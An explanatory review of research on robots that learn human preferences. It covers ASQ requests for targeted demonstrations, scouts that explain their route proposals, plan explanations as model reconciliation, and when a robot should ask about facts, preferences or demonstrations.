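Somebody guiding a robot arm that carries a coffee cup may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at a distance of 15 cm, then 35 cm, then 60 cm. Perhaps they don't care about the laptop, or perhaps they had too much else to think about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express this ambiguity by writing the probability of a demonstrated movement τ as

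P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person values it and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. The formula contains only the product of θᵢ and βᵢ. If the product is near zero, the robot can't tell indifference from inattention.

Their method, ASQ, uses the variation between demonstrations to decide what to ask about:

1. It calculates the variance of each feature. The three distances above have a variance of about 508 cm². Passes at 38, 40 and 41 cm would have a variance of only 2.3 cm².
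2. It compares these variances with those of simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to each feature, and selects the most probable set of neglected features. A language model can first remove features that don't matter to the task.
3. The robot names the neglected feature, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.
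4. It learns from both sets of demonstrations. The new ones receive more weight on the feature it named, and the original ones receive more weight on the others.

The researchers first tested this with a simulated Jaco arm carrying a cup. The robot had to keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, and avoid both a laptop and a person. Simulated users gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of these aims, then up to five more on request. When the users had neglected one aim, ASQ recovered what they wanted better than requests about randomly chosen features. When they had neglected two, it still did better, but by varying amounts. The test suited the method because the simulated users followed the same model of attention as the demonstrators who supplied the reference variances.

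In the user study, 12 people guided a real Franka arm, and the researchers measured how much these demonstrations improved the robot's learned reward.

| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Average change in normalized reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed how it would currently do the task | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The difference was statistically significant, but it depended on the weighting in step 4. Without the weighting, naming the feature gave −0.017, about the same as no guidance. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three groups, the differences between them were no longer significant. They argue that the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to focus on. If so, much of the request's benefit comes from the robot knowing which part of the new demonstrations to learn from.

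Naming a feature did not make the request clear. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance, while others moved the arm as far away as they could. The average distance hardly changed. The requests also didn't measurably reduce the workload. Five participants preferred seeing the robot's current movement, five preferred hearing the feature named, and two preferred no guidance.

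The study did not test whether the request distinguishes indifference from inattention. The researchers told participants that all four aims mattered, and the robot always named the right one. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters to the person. A mistaken belief could produce the same scattered distances, for instance if the person hadn't noticed a laptop behind a stack of books. The robot's request would then tell them about the laptop before they had any preference to demonstrate.

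### Scouts that explain their proposals

People may give better feedback when they know what the robot is trying to do. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with an online game in which a player commands three robot scouts on a map of 400 squares. The scouts have to find a safe route while balancing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The researchers gave each player percentages for how much each goal mattered. The scouts started by assuming 25% for each goal and had to infer the real percentages during the game.

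In each round, the scouts propose the routes that look best under their current estimate. The player accepts or rejects each proposal, and the scouts revise their estimate and move. They interpret an acceptance using a version of the choice formula that compares plans with and without the proposed route. They also assume that the player is trying to teach them, so they consider why the player chose this combination of answers over others.

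Yuan and colleagues chose not to have the scouts make the most informative proposals, because those would often be the ones the scouts were least sure about. Such proposals could make the scouts look unreliable and hide their current beliefs.

The 135 players in the analysis saw proposals alone, proposals with a one-sentence reason, or proposals with a fuller account of the gains and drawbacks. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated.

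| What the player saw | Agreement between the scouts' estimate and the player's values | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | 32.3 minutes |

If no goals are tied, a τ of 0.2 means that the scouts ordered 60% of the pairs of goals correctly, and 0.5 means 75%. Guessing would get half right. Explanations helped, but the scouts' rankings of the goals still differed noticeably from the players'.

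What the scouts learned did not differ significantly between brief and full explanations. Full explanations gave players a better idea of what the scouts believed, but took almost ten minutes longer. Players who saw only proposals did not get better at judging the scouts' beliefs during the game. The three groups did not differ in how much they trusted the scouts.

The researchers assigned the values, so the game tested whether scouts could infer a written mission, which is probably easier than working out what someone wants in their own kitchen. The game also left little room for disagreement about facts, because players saw the map only through the scouts' reports.

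### Explanations that correct the person's model

A robot's explanation can also concern the world or the robot's own abilities. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, consider a robot whose plan is the best one in its own model but looks wrong in the person's. If Mᴴ is the person's model and π is the robot's plan, they look for the smallest set of corrections ε such that

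C(π, Mᴴ + ε) = C*(Mᴴ + ε)

C is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, and C* is the cost of the best plan in that model. Every correction must bring the person's model closer to the robot's.

When the robot goes to the dishwasher to get the mug, the person wonders why, because they believe the mug is on the shelf. Saying "Your mug is in the dishwasher" is enough to make the plan look sensible. The robot doesn't need to mention the hall lamp, even if they disagree about that too.

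The shortest explanation of a plan can stop working as the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot, later used by Grover and colleagues, that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving. The person doesn't know about either requirement, or that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The robot plans to tuck in its arm and then move. Telling the person that moving requires a tucked arm explains the plan. But if they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will think the robot has forgotten a step.

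A *monotonic* explanation avoids this by covering everything the plan relies on. Here the robot would say that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan then remains the best one no matter what else the person learns about the robot's model.

The researchers tested their algorithms on standard planning problems. When the two models differed in ten ways, the shortest explanation needed only two or three corrections in block-stacking problems and one or two in planetary rover problems. Delivery problems with five differences needed four or five corrections. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

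No people took part in these tests, and the shortest explanation may not be the clearest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, reports that users place different value on explanations that are equivalent in theory.

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the person's model and that the robot's own model is correct. The second assumption is reasonable for the robot's own body, since its designers know when it will topple. The assumption is much riskier for the location of a mug that a flatmate can move, as it is in Ho and Tran's method. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that when the truth is unknown, the robot may have to consider several possible models and refine them through dialogue. Asking a question about the world state is one way to do that.

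### Combining them, and in what order

The robot should usually identify the object first, because even an accurate answer is useless if it is about the wrong blue mug. It should then check anything it can settle with a quick look, and ask the person about facts they are better placed to know.

A robot should generally settle the facts before asking about preferences, because people choose between outcomes as they imagine them. Suppose the person values the blue mug at w = 3 and could have a glass in one minute. If they think the mug is on the shelf and will also take one minute, the choice formula gives a 95% chance that they choose the mug. If they know it is in a dishwasher with four minutes left to run, and so will take five minutes, the chance falls to 27%. A robot that asks before mentioning the dishwasher is likely to get an answer the person would want to change.

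The order reverses when nobody knows the fact. If the person has already said they don't know where the mug is, asking again won't reduce the 24 seconds the robot expects to lose. Asking "Would a glass do?" takes 5 seconds, and a yes lets the robot skip the search. If a glass is within reach, the question is worth asking when the chance of a yes is above 5/24, or about 21%.

*AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, counts a robot as correct on preferences only if it always asks about them, because preferences are hard to predict. By its standard, a robot should ask less often about common sense, though obvious questions are more acceptable when safety is at stake. Always asking is a sensible standard for a test, but a home robot that followed it would disregard the person's earlier answers and the burden of interrupting them.

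A robot learning a new task has to choose between asking for a preference and asking for a demonstration. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes a simple method that compares what each request would teach the robot with the burden it puts on the person. Since bits of information, new skills and a person's time have no common unit, the method needs a scaling factor, and changing that factor can change which request the robot makes.

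The robot should give explanations after checking its own model but before asking for feedback on its plans, because the scouts learned more from players who knew the reasons for the scouts' proposals. If the robot explains that the mug is in the dishwasher and the person replies that they have just looked there, the robot should go back to asking and looking instead of explaining again, because the reply is new evidence about the mug.
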